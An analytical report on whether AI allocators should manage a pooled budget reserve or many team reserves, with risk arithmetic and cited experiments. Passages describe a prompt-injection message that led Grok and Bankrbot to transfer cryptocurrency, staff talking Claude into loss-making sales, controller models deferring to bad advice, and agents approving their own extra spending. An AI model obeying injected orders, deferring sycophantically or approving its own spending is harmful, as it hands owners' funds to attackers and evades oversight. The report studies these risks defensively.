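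Both benchmarks somewhat overstate how well the alternatives would do. The reference uses success rates known in advance, and it benefits from luck because it picks the best of several rates that each rest on only five runs. The gap of 1.16 problems is therefore an upper estimate of what better allocation could recover. The result for the equal split is also weaker than it looks, because a problem counts as solved if any of the 25 separate runs solved it within a sixth of the budget. If a model solves a problem one time in five, at least one of five runs will succeed about two times in three.

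The problems came in random order, so the effect of order is cleaner evidence. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels. At the tight budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the tokens that could be traced to a problem, compared with an equal share of 17%. An allocator with the same habit would spend much of the pool on early requests and leave little for later ones. Judging other teams' requests differs from working through a list of problems, so an allocator may not have this habit, but owners could easily check for it.

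Simple rules helped only sometimes. One rule made the model try every problem once before taking a second step on any of them. With tools and a tight budget, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 solved coding problems, and the two other models tested also improved at coding. But on abstract reasoning, the score of Tencent's Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues think the results differed because a first attempt at a program can be compiled and tested, which gives feedback on whether more effort will help. Models with nearly the same general ability, as measured by a composite of more than 50 benchmarks, differed widely in how much they lost to bad allocation.

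### Dividing by judgement or by formula

An AI allocator can leave the division of a budget to an ordinary algorithm. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to split a sum of money among the four phases of a coding task: planning, breaking the task into parts, writing the code and refining it. In one, the model chose the split. In the other, the model only estimated how many tokens each phase would need to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality, and an algorithm calculated the split from those estimates.

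The algorithm turns each pair of estimates into a curve of diminishing returns,

f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx))

where x is the money spent on a phase, a is the most the phase can contribute and b is how quickly it gets there. In the simpler of two versions, the algorithm adds up the curves and looks for the split at which one more dollar is worth the same in every phase:

a·b·e^(−bx) = λ

The common value λ is the price of money within the task. A phase whose first dollar is worth less than λ gets nothing.

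The same method would work for teams. Suppose two teams each have work worth up to 100 points, and the first needs 10 units to reach half that value while the second needs 30. If they share 20 units, the best split is about 17 and 3, which yields 76 points, compared with 71 for an equal split. If they share 60 units, the best split is about 27 and 33, which yields only half a point more than an equal split, so good allocation matters more when the budget is small.

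Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found this too. They tested 150 coding tasks, first with half the money each would normally cost. The better version of the algorithm kept 94.4% of the quality achieved without a limit, and the model's own split kept 88.1% at almost the same cost. With 80% of the money, the figures were 98.1% and 94.3%, though the algorithm's split also cost more. On easy tasks, the methods did about equally well unless the budget was very small.

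When the model split the budget itself, it gave about half to refining on both easy and hard tasks, while the algorithm gave refining 30–45% on easy tasks and 60–66% on harder ones. The model assigned 30.2% of the budget to phases that couldn't use it, compared with 20.1% for the algorithm. A shared pool can turn back into idle local stocks in the same way. If an allocator grants a team 60 units and the team can use only 42, the other 18 sit idle even though nobody chose to hoard them.

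Even when the researchers gave the model the finished curves and let it choose the split, it scored more than four points (out of 100) below the algorithm. Cruder rules sometimes did well. Dividing the budget in proportion to past spending beat the model's own split on the coding tasks and tied with one version of the algorithm. On a set of question-answering tasks, equal shares matched the algorithm, while the model's own split scored about 9.5 percentage points lower.

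These experiments mostly used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the algorithm also came out ahead when newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro made the estimates. At the half budget, the estimates cost about a third as much as the budget itself. Still, for grants of any size, the results favour asking an AI what each team would gain from 10, 20 or 40 units and leaving the arithmetic to a short program. The teams would still supply most of the information behind the estimates, so their exaggerations would affect the program's allocations.

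### Keeping cash for later months

A reserve also has to last, and few tests measure whether an AI can keep one from running out. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put eleven models in charge of a simulated company's finances for up to 132 months. Each month the model could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, try to raise money or do nothing. Funding took one to six months to arrive and came to 70–100% of the amount requested. A run ended early if the cash balance fell below zero, and only 16% of runs lasted the full period. A model with 9 billion parameters did much better than one with 397 billion. The company had no competing teams, so the failures come from bad timing rather than from dividing money badly. An allocator that must keep a shared pool solvent faces the same problem of having to act before a shortage is visible.

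*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that moved capital between business units on conflicting advice from four simulated executives. The models were better at producing plans that obeyed the rules than at judging how much to move. When the signals were ambiguous, they tended to move too little, and in other cases they followed one adviser and neglected the rest. The evidence is thin, with five small or older models, 13 scenarios and one run of each. But an allocator that moved too little would look much like a hoarder, since the money would stay where it was while teams went short.

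### Which requests an AI prefers

So far the allocators have mainly made errors, such as misjudging how much a phase can use, rather than shown bias. An allocator is biased if it leans the same way every time for a reason unrelated to what the grant would achieve.

The best-documented bias is a preference for text written by AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). Only 13 research assistants provided the human comparison, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

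Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found no detectable sign that each model recognises and favours its own writing. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models seem to share a preference for model-written text, so an organisation probably couldn't remove the bias by buying its allocator and agents from different companies. Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts often decided the choice. In one pairing a model took the first text 92% of the time, and in another 11%.

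Newer models show a similar preference when they score research plans, which are closer to funding requests. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected 32 one-page plans for eight projects. For each project, an expert wrote one plan and three AI models wrote one each. Four human reviewers, who did not know who wrote each plan, gave the human and AI plans about the same average score, 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.5 on average and the human plans 3.6, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.4 and 3.5. Both AI reviewers scored Claude's plans lowest among the AI plans, which fits Żatuchin's result.

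The AI reviewers were not necessarily wrong. The scoring guide rewarded precise lists of tools, realistic timelines and attention to risk, and the AI plans had exhaustive tool lists and a standard step for managing risk. The AI reviewers may have given credit for these where human reviewers saw padding. Nobody carried out the plans to see which would have worked. Either way, an allocator that scores plans like this would fund those that are thorough on paper, which takes an agent almost no effort. Requiring a standard form may not help much, because all 32 plans already followed the same template and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar in the human ones.

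Models also respond to what a request is about. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that models often recommend AI when asked for advice on investments, careers or start-ups. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes allocators that kept assigning tasks to recipients with prestigious profiles but only moderate returns, which lowered the group's total welfare. An allocator with both habits might favour the AI research team over the payroll team, regardless of how either team used its last grant.

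The reason given for a need can greatly change how much money an AI allocates to it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. Needs with an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than needs that followed from the person's own choice. Those received $691 more than needs blamed on something stigmatised, such as drinking. People often judge need this way too, and an organisation might want to spend less on careless teams. But a reserve is supposed to cover surprises, and a team that went over budget through its own mistake may still have the most valuable use for the money.

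Lukk's results also show how an owner could miss a bias. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, most models split the money equally nearly every time, and the average gap between groups was $36. When the requests also differed in their details, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap was $121. An owner who tests an allocator by submitting the same request under two teams' names will probably see equal grants even if the allocator is biased.

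### What error and bias do to the pool

Some error is tolerable in small or urgent grants, and many draws on a reserve are one or the other. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports low but positive correlations between AI scores and reviewers' scores. It suggests that AI decisions might be acceptable on their own for emergency funding, or for grants too small to justify an expert's time.

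How much a mistake costs depends on whether mistakes cancel. Take the 16 teams again, with unrelated needs and a pool of 160 units. Suppose the allocator's grants miss what each team needs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 units, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. This adds to the variance of each team's draw, and the pool needed for the same cover is

2 × √(20² + 10²) × √16 ≈ 179 units

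which is 19 more than before. Now suppose the allocator gives every team 10 units too many, perhaps because all of them have agents that write persuasive requests. Nothing cancels, and the pool has to grow by 16 × 10 = 160 units, to 320. With n teams, the total of the random misses grows with √n, while the total of the biased ones grows with n. A larger pool therefore absorbs random error better but gives no protection against a bias that applies to everyone.

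Hamri and Talgam-Cohen saw the same contrast in their own system. When they added independent errors, typically 50%, to the model's estimates, the average score fell by only 1.4 points. When errors of that size were correlated, the algorithm lost its whole advantage over the model's own split.

A bias may also favour some teams at the expense of others. If eight teams each get 10 units too many and eight get 10 too few, an owner who looks only at the total will not notice, but the teams will, because the same ones lose every week. Over ten weeks, random misses of 10 units would typically leave a team about 32 units ahead or behind, while a steady bias would leave a team it disfavours 100 behind. A preference for model-written text would produce this pattern if a few teams still wrote their own requests, but not if agents wrote them all.

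Teams that expect to lose out have a reason to leave the pool. Suppose four of the 16 conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the allocator will not help them, and each goes back to holding 40 units. Those four hold 160 units between them, and the other 12 still need a pool of about 139. The total is about 299 units instead of 160, even if the allocator serves the remaining teams perfectly.

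## How requesters and outsiders can steer an AI allocator

A team that expects to lose out can also stay in the pool and learn which requests the allocator favors. If it favors long, confident requests that read as if a model wrote them, the team can have its agent write them. The allocator's bias then does more than misdirect the reserve. It becomes a means of capture once somebody uses it to control where the reserve goes.

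Requesters can steer an AI allocator by arguing their case. This may not take much skill. In Project Vend, an experiment in which a version of Claude ran a small office shop, Anthropic employees goaded the AI into selling products at a substantial loss. Outsiders have no right to request anything, but they can pose as someone with authority over the reserve. The people who configure and operate the allocator don't need to persuade it, because they can change its instructions or its data.

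### Coding agents and their own budgets

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested how AI agents behave when they need more money and how easily other AIs can be persuaded to grant it. Ramp has a commercial interest in the results because it sells tools for controlling company spending. ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* describes one of these tools, an AI agent that enforces expense policies as transactions occur.

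Ramp gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software, with a budget of 50,000 tokens for each. At first the agent saw only a running count of the tokens it had used and had left, with a warning that going over would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and nothing changed. Finally, Ramp added a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

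An agent that never asks for units isn't lobbying anyone, but the allocator gets no warning when that agent is about to run out. Units will tend to go to teams whose agents do ask.

In Ramp's next test, when the 50,000 tokens ran out, the agent had to approve more spending for itself or stop. It approved 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. It is worrying that a change of wording can move a spending decision by 18 percentage points, but the 79% is not clearly a mistake. The agent had been told to finish the task, faced no penalty for using more tokens, and was certain to fail if it stopped. Most people would carry on too, which is why companies rarely let employees approve their own expenses.

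### Advice from a colleague

Ramp therefore gave the decision to a second model, the controller, which works like an allocator that handles one request at a time. When the coding agent hit its limit, it froze. The controller saw the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the agent's own opinion of its progress. Approving more spending earned the controller 1 point if the task went on to succeed and 0 if it failed. Denying it always earned ½. If the probability of success is p, approval is worth p points on average, so the controller should approve when

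p > ½

Ramp tested six models on 100 tasks that had reached their budget limit. Only half would succeed with more budget, so always approving, always denying or tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time. On the evidence alone, the models were right 49–67% of the time. Coin tosses would typically score within 5 points of 50%, so only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance.

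Ramp writes that four of the six models approved "in almost every case", but its own figures imply that every model approved between 53% and 59% of requests. The models turned down many requests, but most couldn't tell which ones to turn down.

Ramp then varied what the controllers knew. Telling them that about half of such tasks succeed made little difference, as one would expect, since approving and denying are worth the same at even odds. When Ramp gave them the true odds for each task, all six models made the right decision every time. In two other versions, the controller read a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was always right in one version and always wrong in the other.

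| Controller | Right with no advice | Right with bad advice | Right with good advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

Averaged over good and bad advice, GPT-5.4 Mini did what the colleague recommended in 96% of its decisions, and four of the other models did so in 78–90%. Opus 4.6 did so in only 56%, partly because it approved most requests whatever the colleague recommended. In one case where the work would have succeeded, Opus 4.6 approved the request because a patch already existed and test scripts had run. Opus 4.7 judged the odds to be even and denied it because the colleague had recommended denial. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly.

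A controller that does little better than chance should follow advice from anyone who is right more often than it is. On Ramp's figures, a colleague who was right 60% of the time would improve the accuracy of all six models, though Opus 4.7's by less than a percentage point. But an allocator gets much of its advice from requesters, who want the money whatever the odds of success. If a requester recommended approval every time, and the controllers followed it as readily as they followed the colleague, five of the six would approve roughly 80–95% of its requests, including most of the hopeless ones.

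Ramp did not test this directly, since its controllers never read the coding agent's own case. Zhou and colleagues found that agents overstate their confidence when winning a slot is all that counts. Although the two experiments used different tasks, together they suggest that requesters will exaggerate when it helps them and that allocators will often believe them. Ramp links the deference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever view someone states.

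Ramp reports that its findings held when it rephrased the prompts, changed the coding model and repeated the runs, but it gives no figures for these checks. All six controllers are older than the best current models, which may be harder to sway. The difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. However, Opus 4.7 followed bad advice more often than the older Opus 4.6, so owners can't count on each new version to be more independent.

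The controllers scored perfectly when given the true odds, which suggests that their arithmetic was fine and that they had lacked information. It also suggests that whoever supplies the odds can determine the decision. Ramp never gave its controllers false odds, but a controller that accepts a true figure of 70% without checking it would probably accept an invented one.

### Messages that pose as orders

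A language model receives its instructions and all other input as text, so it can treat a stranger's message as an instruction. In May 2026, an attacker exploited this to empty a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that the attacker sent a message through the social network X that tricked Grok and a second AI agent, Bankrbot, into transferring 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB. The entry values the tokens at $150,000–200,000 in one place and $155,000–180,000 in another. Its text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

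The transfer went through because of how the AI systems interpreted the message, and the attacker did not need a flaw in the code that governs the tokens. Neither system was dividing a budget between teams, but an allocator with custody of a reserve could fail in the same way. If someone fools an AI that only makes recommendations, a person may still catch the bad recommendation, whereas fooling an AI with custody gets them the money.

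Recalls make this harder to prevent. Owners and impostors both want an allocator that releases the reserve promptly when told to. Suppose the allocator judges whether a recall is genuine from its wording alone, and is right 98% of the time. If the owners issue four recalls a year and impostors send 50, the allocator will obey nearly all the genuine ones but also release money to an impostor about once a year. Making it stricter would reduce the thefts but also make it refuse the owners more often.

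The owners can avoid this trade-off by having a separate program, rather than the allocator, check each recall for their digital signature and discard any that lacks it. This would stop most forged orders, unless someone stole the signing key. It wouldn't stop misleading requests from real teams, because those teams are authorized to make requests.

### The people who run the allocator

An operator can steer an allocator without deceiving it, by changing how much weight it gives each team's work. Suppose two teams share 20 units. Each team's work is worth up to 100 points and reaches half that value with 10 units. With the diminishing returns that Hamri and Talgam-Cohen assume, the best split is 10 units each, which yields 50 points per team. If an operator quietly doubles the weight on the first team's work, a program that looks for the best split gives that team 15 units and the other 5.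 The first team's work then yields about 65 points and the second's about 29. The total falls only from 100 to 94, so owners who watch total output could easily miss the change, even though the second team has lost about two fifths of its results.

This risk became a public issue in Albania. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar that had started as a chatbot that January, as a minister. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). AKSHI, the state agency that built and oversees Diella, is now at the centre of a corruption case.

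IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They have also charged two owners of technology companies. A seizure order covers more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the accusations were still under investigation.

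None of the reported charges concerns a decision by Diella, and the contract to develop it was not among the tenders in the case. Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* explains that a story about Diella taking a bribe in bitcoin came from a Croatian satirical site. Diella may never have been able to steer a contract. Shehu reported in February 2026 that it was technically still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

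The investigation continues. Police arrested a businessman in late August, Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported. The High Court has replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report to investigators twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She also has a travel ban. She was still accused when she reported on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

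Diella was supposed to take corruptible people out of spending decisions, but prosecutors accuse AKSHI, the agency that controls it, of corruption. Diella itself is not known to have been captured. AKSHI also manages state databases and procurement processes, so whoever runs it could influence both Diella's instructions and much of its data, and could be bribed to do so. A January 2026 *New York Times* report, reposted by Alfapress, raised the possibility that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or to use inaccurate data. The same report quotes an academic who finds it encouraging that the government has not interfered in the investigation.

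### Why capture pays more with one allocator

People can fool or bribe a team's own budget holder even without a pooled reserve, but pooling increases what they can gain. Someone who takes over one team's reserve gets at most 40 units, while the pool holds 160. If learning to steer a budget holder takes effort worth 100 units, an attack on one team loses at least 60 units, while an attack on the pool can gain 60.

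The pool also refills, and an argument that works on an allocator this week will probably work next week if the model and its instructions stay the same. A requester who can extract only 10 extra units a week recovers the 100 units of effort in ten weeks and comes out ahead after that.

Pooling gives honest teams a reason to lobby as well. A team that holds its own reserve doesn't have to persuade anyone, but once the reserve is central, each team gains from being a little more persuasive than the others, much as divisions lobby a human headquarters. Agents make this easy, since a hundred drafts of a 300-word request take about 40,000 tokens, less than Ramp's budget for a single coding task. If the allocator runs on a model that anyone can buy, a team could also test its drafts on a copy first, which it couldn't do with a finance director.

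These numbers overstate the protection that separate reserves offer if the same model manages all of them. If each of the 16 teams has its own AI budget holder, all running on one model with similar instructions, an argument that works on one will probably work on the rest. Together they hold 640 units, four times as much as the pool. So pooling makes capture more rewarding mainly when the budget holders differ enough that someone would have to persuade each one separately.

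### Logging, testing and correcting one allocator

A single allocator is also easier to defend, because the owners have only one system to examine. Ramp's experiment, for example, tested six models on the same 100 tasks under six conditions, for a total of 3,600 decisions, each with a known right answer. Owners could run a test like this on their own allocator before they trust it with a pool, and again whenever they change the model. They could hardly do the same with the budget holders of 16 teams, who would remember the earlier questions and might object to being tested.

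Such tests can also point to a remedy. All six of Ramp's controllers did better with no advice than with bad advice, so owners who can't check the advice in requests might remove it before the allocator reads them. They would also lose any good advice, which would have raised accuracy by 9–44 points. Owners could instead replace the advice with odds calculated from past projects, which requesters can't easily inflate. Either change would take effect for all 16 teams at once.

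Tests will miss some tricks, since requesters have a reason to look for ones the owners didn't think of. Lukk's results show how an allocator can treat identical requests equally and still favour one group when the details differ. Owners would therefore also need the allocator's log of what it granted to whom.

A log takes time to reveal steering, because honest needs vary so much. Suppose one team talks the allocator into 10 units a week more than it needs. Its honest needs already vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 20 units. Over w weeks, the standard deviation of the average is 20/√w, so the excess reaches two standard deviations when

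10 = 2 × 20/√w

which gives w = 16 weeks. By then the team has taken 160 units too many, as much as the whole pool holds. At that threshold the owners would also have about a 30% chance of suspecting at least one honest team out of 16. If they waited for three standard deviations to avoid this, they would need 36 weeks. They could get an answer sooner by auditing what a few grants actually paid for, and the log would help them choose which ones.

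All of this works only if somebody other than the operators keeps the log and runs the tests. The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but the value of an audit would depend on whether the auditors answer to AKSHI. An operator who can correct an allocator for all 16 teams with one change can also corrupt it that way, and if the same operator can edit the log, the owners may never find out that the allocator was changed.

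## Losses from one large stock compared with many small ones

An organisation can lose a reserve if someone takes control of its holder, or if the holder spends it by mistake or breaks down when teams need the units. The average loss depends on how much each holder controls and how often holders fail.

Suppose *n* teams each hold a reserve of *b* units, and the organisation loses any given reserve with probability *p* in a year. Each reserve adds *pb* to the expected loss, so the total is

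npb

If the organisation keeps one pool of *B* units instead and loses it with probability *q*, the expected loss is

qB

The pool therefore loses less on average as long as

q < p × nb/B

The fraction nb/B is the total held before pooling divided by the total held after. If pooling halves the stock, the average loss rises only if the pool is more than twice as likely to fail as a team's own reserve.

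The 16 teams hold 40 units each in separate reserves, or 160 units in total in a shared pool if their needs are unrelated. Let *p* be the chance of losing each separate reserve and *q* the chance of losing the pool. When both are 5%, the expected loss is 16 × 0.05 × 40 = 32 units with separate reserves and 0.05 × 160 = 8 units with the pool. If *p* stays at 5%, the pool has the lower expected loss until *q* reaches 20%.

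### Average losses and large losses

If the separate reserves fail independently, the organisation loses at least one of them in 56% of years, but usually only one or two. It loses 160 units or more only if at least four fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.7%. The pool loses nothing in 95% of years and all 160 units in the other 5%. So pooling cuts the average loss by three quarters but makes a loss of 160 units or more about seven times as likely.

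Losing the pool also does more harm than losing four separate reserves, which would leave the other 12 teams with theirs. Until it refilled the pool, the organisation would run short in about half of all weeks, instead of one in 44.

The pool's advantage over separate reserves shrinks as the pool grows. If the teams' needs have a correlation of 0.3, the pool has to hold about 375 units, and it breaks even with separate reserves at a failure risk of about 8.5%. If padded requests raise its target to 563 units, the advantage almost disappears.

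| Arrangement | Total held | Expected loss at 5% risk | Chance of losing at least 160 units | Risk at which the pool breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 reserves, independent failures | 640 | 32 | 0.7% | – |
| 16 reserves, always failing together | 640 | 32 | 5% | – |
| Pool, unrelated needs | 160 | 8 | 5% | 20% |
| Pool, correlation of 0.3 | 375 | 19 | 5% | 8.5% |
| Pool, padded requests | 563 | 28 | 5% | 5.7% |

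Separate stocks look best when pooling wouldn't reduce the total at all. Schmitt, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Centralization versus decentralization*, found that when demand is certain but supply may fail, keeping a company's inventory in several places makes costs less variable and is the better design. The same is true of the 16 teams. Moving all 640 units to one place would leave the expected loss at 32 units but raise its standard deviation from 35 to 140. Cutting the pool to 160 units would bring the standard deviation back to 35. Chopra and Sodhi (2014), in *Reducing the Risk of Supply Chain Disruptions*, likewise advise companies to segment their supply chains and avoid centralising resources too much.

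### When local holders fail together

The 0.7% figure depends on the teams' holders failing independently. If one percentage point of each reserve's 5% risk instead comes from a fault that would empty all 16, the expected loss is still 32 units, but the chance of losing at least 160 roughly doubles to 1.3%, including a 1% chance of losing all 640 at once. If the entire 5% comes from a shared fault, the separate reserves are as likely to fail as the pool, and a failure loses four times as much.

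Separate budgets can fail together if the AIs that hold them all run on one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and warns that the AIs' agreement can look like reliability. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for running institutional investments with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that if the agents share a model, their correlated errors could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet".

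Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. They gave small open models questions with one right and one wrong answer, and compared which questions each run got wrong. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, and those of two different models 0.40. They converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters,

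N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies count as about 1.4 forecasters. Sixteen copies also count as about 1.4, and 16 different models as about 2.3.

If the teams' holders failed with a correlation of 0.68, the standard deviation of the total loss from their separate reserves would be 117 units instead of 35. The standard deviation of the pool's loss would still be 35, because the pool has only one holder. Correlation enters this calculation the same way it entered the formula for the size of the pool. So if a pool and a local reserve are equally likely to fail, losses from separate reserves vary more than losses from the pool whenever the holders' failures are more closely correlated than the teams' needs.

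The figure of 0.68 may be too high for this purpose. Begin and colleagues took their questions from a test of popular misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are likely to share. Getting a question wrong is also different from giving away a reserve. Still, the 0.7% figure holds only if the correlation is close to zero, and these results give no evidence that it is that low for copies of one model.

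Using different models helps, but it's less clear that buying them from different companies adds anything. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, both found much less independence among different models than would be needed. Ross and colleagues had seven models trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then correlated what was left. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, but not significantly higher for pairs from the same provider than for pairs from different providers. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from mixing providers.

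In the same paper, Ross and colleagues gave all the AI traders in a simulated market the same commentary, which wrongly described the asset as overvalued. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Sixteen budget holders that read the same false report about next month's prices could all make the same kind of spending mistake, even if they run on different models.

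Shared instructions can also make separate budget holders fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, which wrote 48 versions using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of these joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous spending policy could similarly lead 16 budget holders to fail together, and the 1986 result suggests that human holders would not be fully independent either.

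Redundancy still helped in that experiment. When three versions voted on each answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But separate budget holders each decide alone about their own 40 units, so the others can't outvote the ones that go wrong.

Giving the holders different roles may be an easy way to make their errors less correlated. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies of one model distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation of their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy. The correlation they measured between different models was only slightly lower, at 0.40.

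### Larger targets and better protection

So far this report has treated the risks to the pool and the separate reserves as fixed, but the size of a stock affects its risk. A larger stock attracts more attacks because the same effort can win more.

A larger stock also justifies more protection. Suppose a safeguard uses 4 units a year per holder. For a 160-unit pool, it saves more than it uses if it lowers the annual risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. For a 40-unit reserve with a 5% risk, the expected loss is only 2 units a year, so the safeguard cannot save as much as it uses. Protecting all 16 reserves would take 64 units a year, twice their combined expected loss.

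Bitcoin exchanges are one of the few cases where we can see which effect is stronger. In *Beware the Middleman*, Moore and Christin (2013) collected data on 40 exchanges that had opened over the previous three years. Nine had suffered a security breach and 18 had closed, often wiping out customers' balances. They estimated that an exchange handling 275 bitcoins a day had a 20% chance of a breach, while one handling 5,570 had a 70% chance. On these estimates, each doubling of daily volume multiplies the odds of a breach (the chance of a breach divided by the chance of none) by 1.67.

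If an internal reserve followed the same slope, starting from a 5% risk at 40 units, a pool of 160 units would have a risk of about 13%, below its break-even point of 20%. Its expected loss would be about 21 units, compared with 32 for the separate reserves. A pool of 375 units would have a risk of about 22%, above its break-even point of 8.5%, and an expected loss of 81 units. On these numbers, pooling lowers the expected loss only if it greatly reduces the total stock.

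The slope is very uncertain because it rests on nine breaches. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller pool's risk is 7% to 30%, so that pool might be better or worse than separate reserves. For the larger pool, the interval is 8% to 61%, nearly all of it above break-even. Moore and Christin also measured exchanges' trading volume rather than their holdings. Anyone on the internet could attack an exchange, whereas an organisation's reserve mostly has to withstand its own teams and operators.

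The estimates already include the effect of any extra security the busier exchanges bought, so that security didn't make up for the extra attacks. But each doubling of volume went with a 16% lower rate of closure, which Moore and Christin expected because exchanges earn fees on trades. Thirteen of the 18 closures followed no publicly announced breach, so customers of a small exchange avoided some theft but were more likely to see it shut down. Mt. Gox, by far the busiest exchange in the data, collapsed in early 2014 even though the model put its risk of closure at about half the baseline.

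Losses from more recent thefts are highly concentrated. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis showing that the three largest hacks made up 69% of losses from cryptocurrency services. There were also 158,000 thefts from personal wallets. Asia Times reports Chainalysis's explanation that thieves seldom obtain the keys of large services with professional security teams, but take enormous sums when they do. Global Ledger (2026), a company that sells crypto-tracking tools, attributes 63.9% of all losses in the first half of 2026 to three incidents.

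One would expect pooled stocks to fail rarely but with large losses, and these figures fit that pattern. We can't tell from them whether pooled money is less safe per dollar, because they leave out how much money the large services and the personal wallets each held.

### When partial centralisation raises exposure

Financial regulators have faced a similar choice over derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Dealers used to hold most of these contracts directly with each other. A clearing house can instead stand between them, so that each dealer owes money to the clearing house or is owed money by it. Duffie and Zhu (2011) showed in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* that moving one class of contracts to a clearing house can increase the average amount a dealer stands to lose when others default.

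The reason is that dealers net what they owe each other. If one dealer owes another $10 million on interest-rate contracts and is owed $7 million on credit contracts, only $3 million is at risk between them. If the credit contracts move to a clearing house, each dealer can offset them against credit contracts with everyone else, but can no longer offset them against interest-rate contracts with the same partner.

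Take *N* dealers who trade *K* classes of contract with each other, and suppose all the positions are unrelated and of similar size. A dealer's expected exposure is then proportional to

(N − 1)√K

before one class moves to the clearing house, and to

(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1)

afterwards. The first term has shrunk because each pair of dealers now nets one class fewer. The added term is the dealer's exposure to the clearing house. With 12 dealers and two classes, exposure falls from 15.6 to 14.3. With five classes it rises from 24.6 to 25.3, because each pair of dealers was already cancelling so much between themselves.

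Duffie and Zhu also found that clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always leaves more exposure than clearing them all in one. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extended their analysis to other patterns of trading. When a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class raises both the average exposure and its variance. In intermediate cases, the average rises but the variance falls. The reverse happens when the 16 teams replace their 640 units with a pool of 375.

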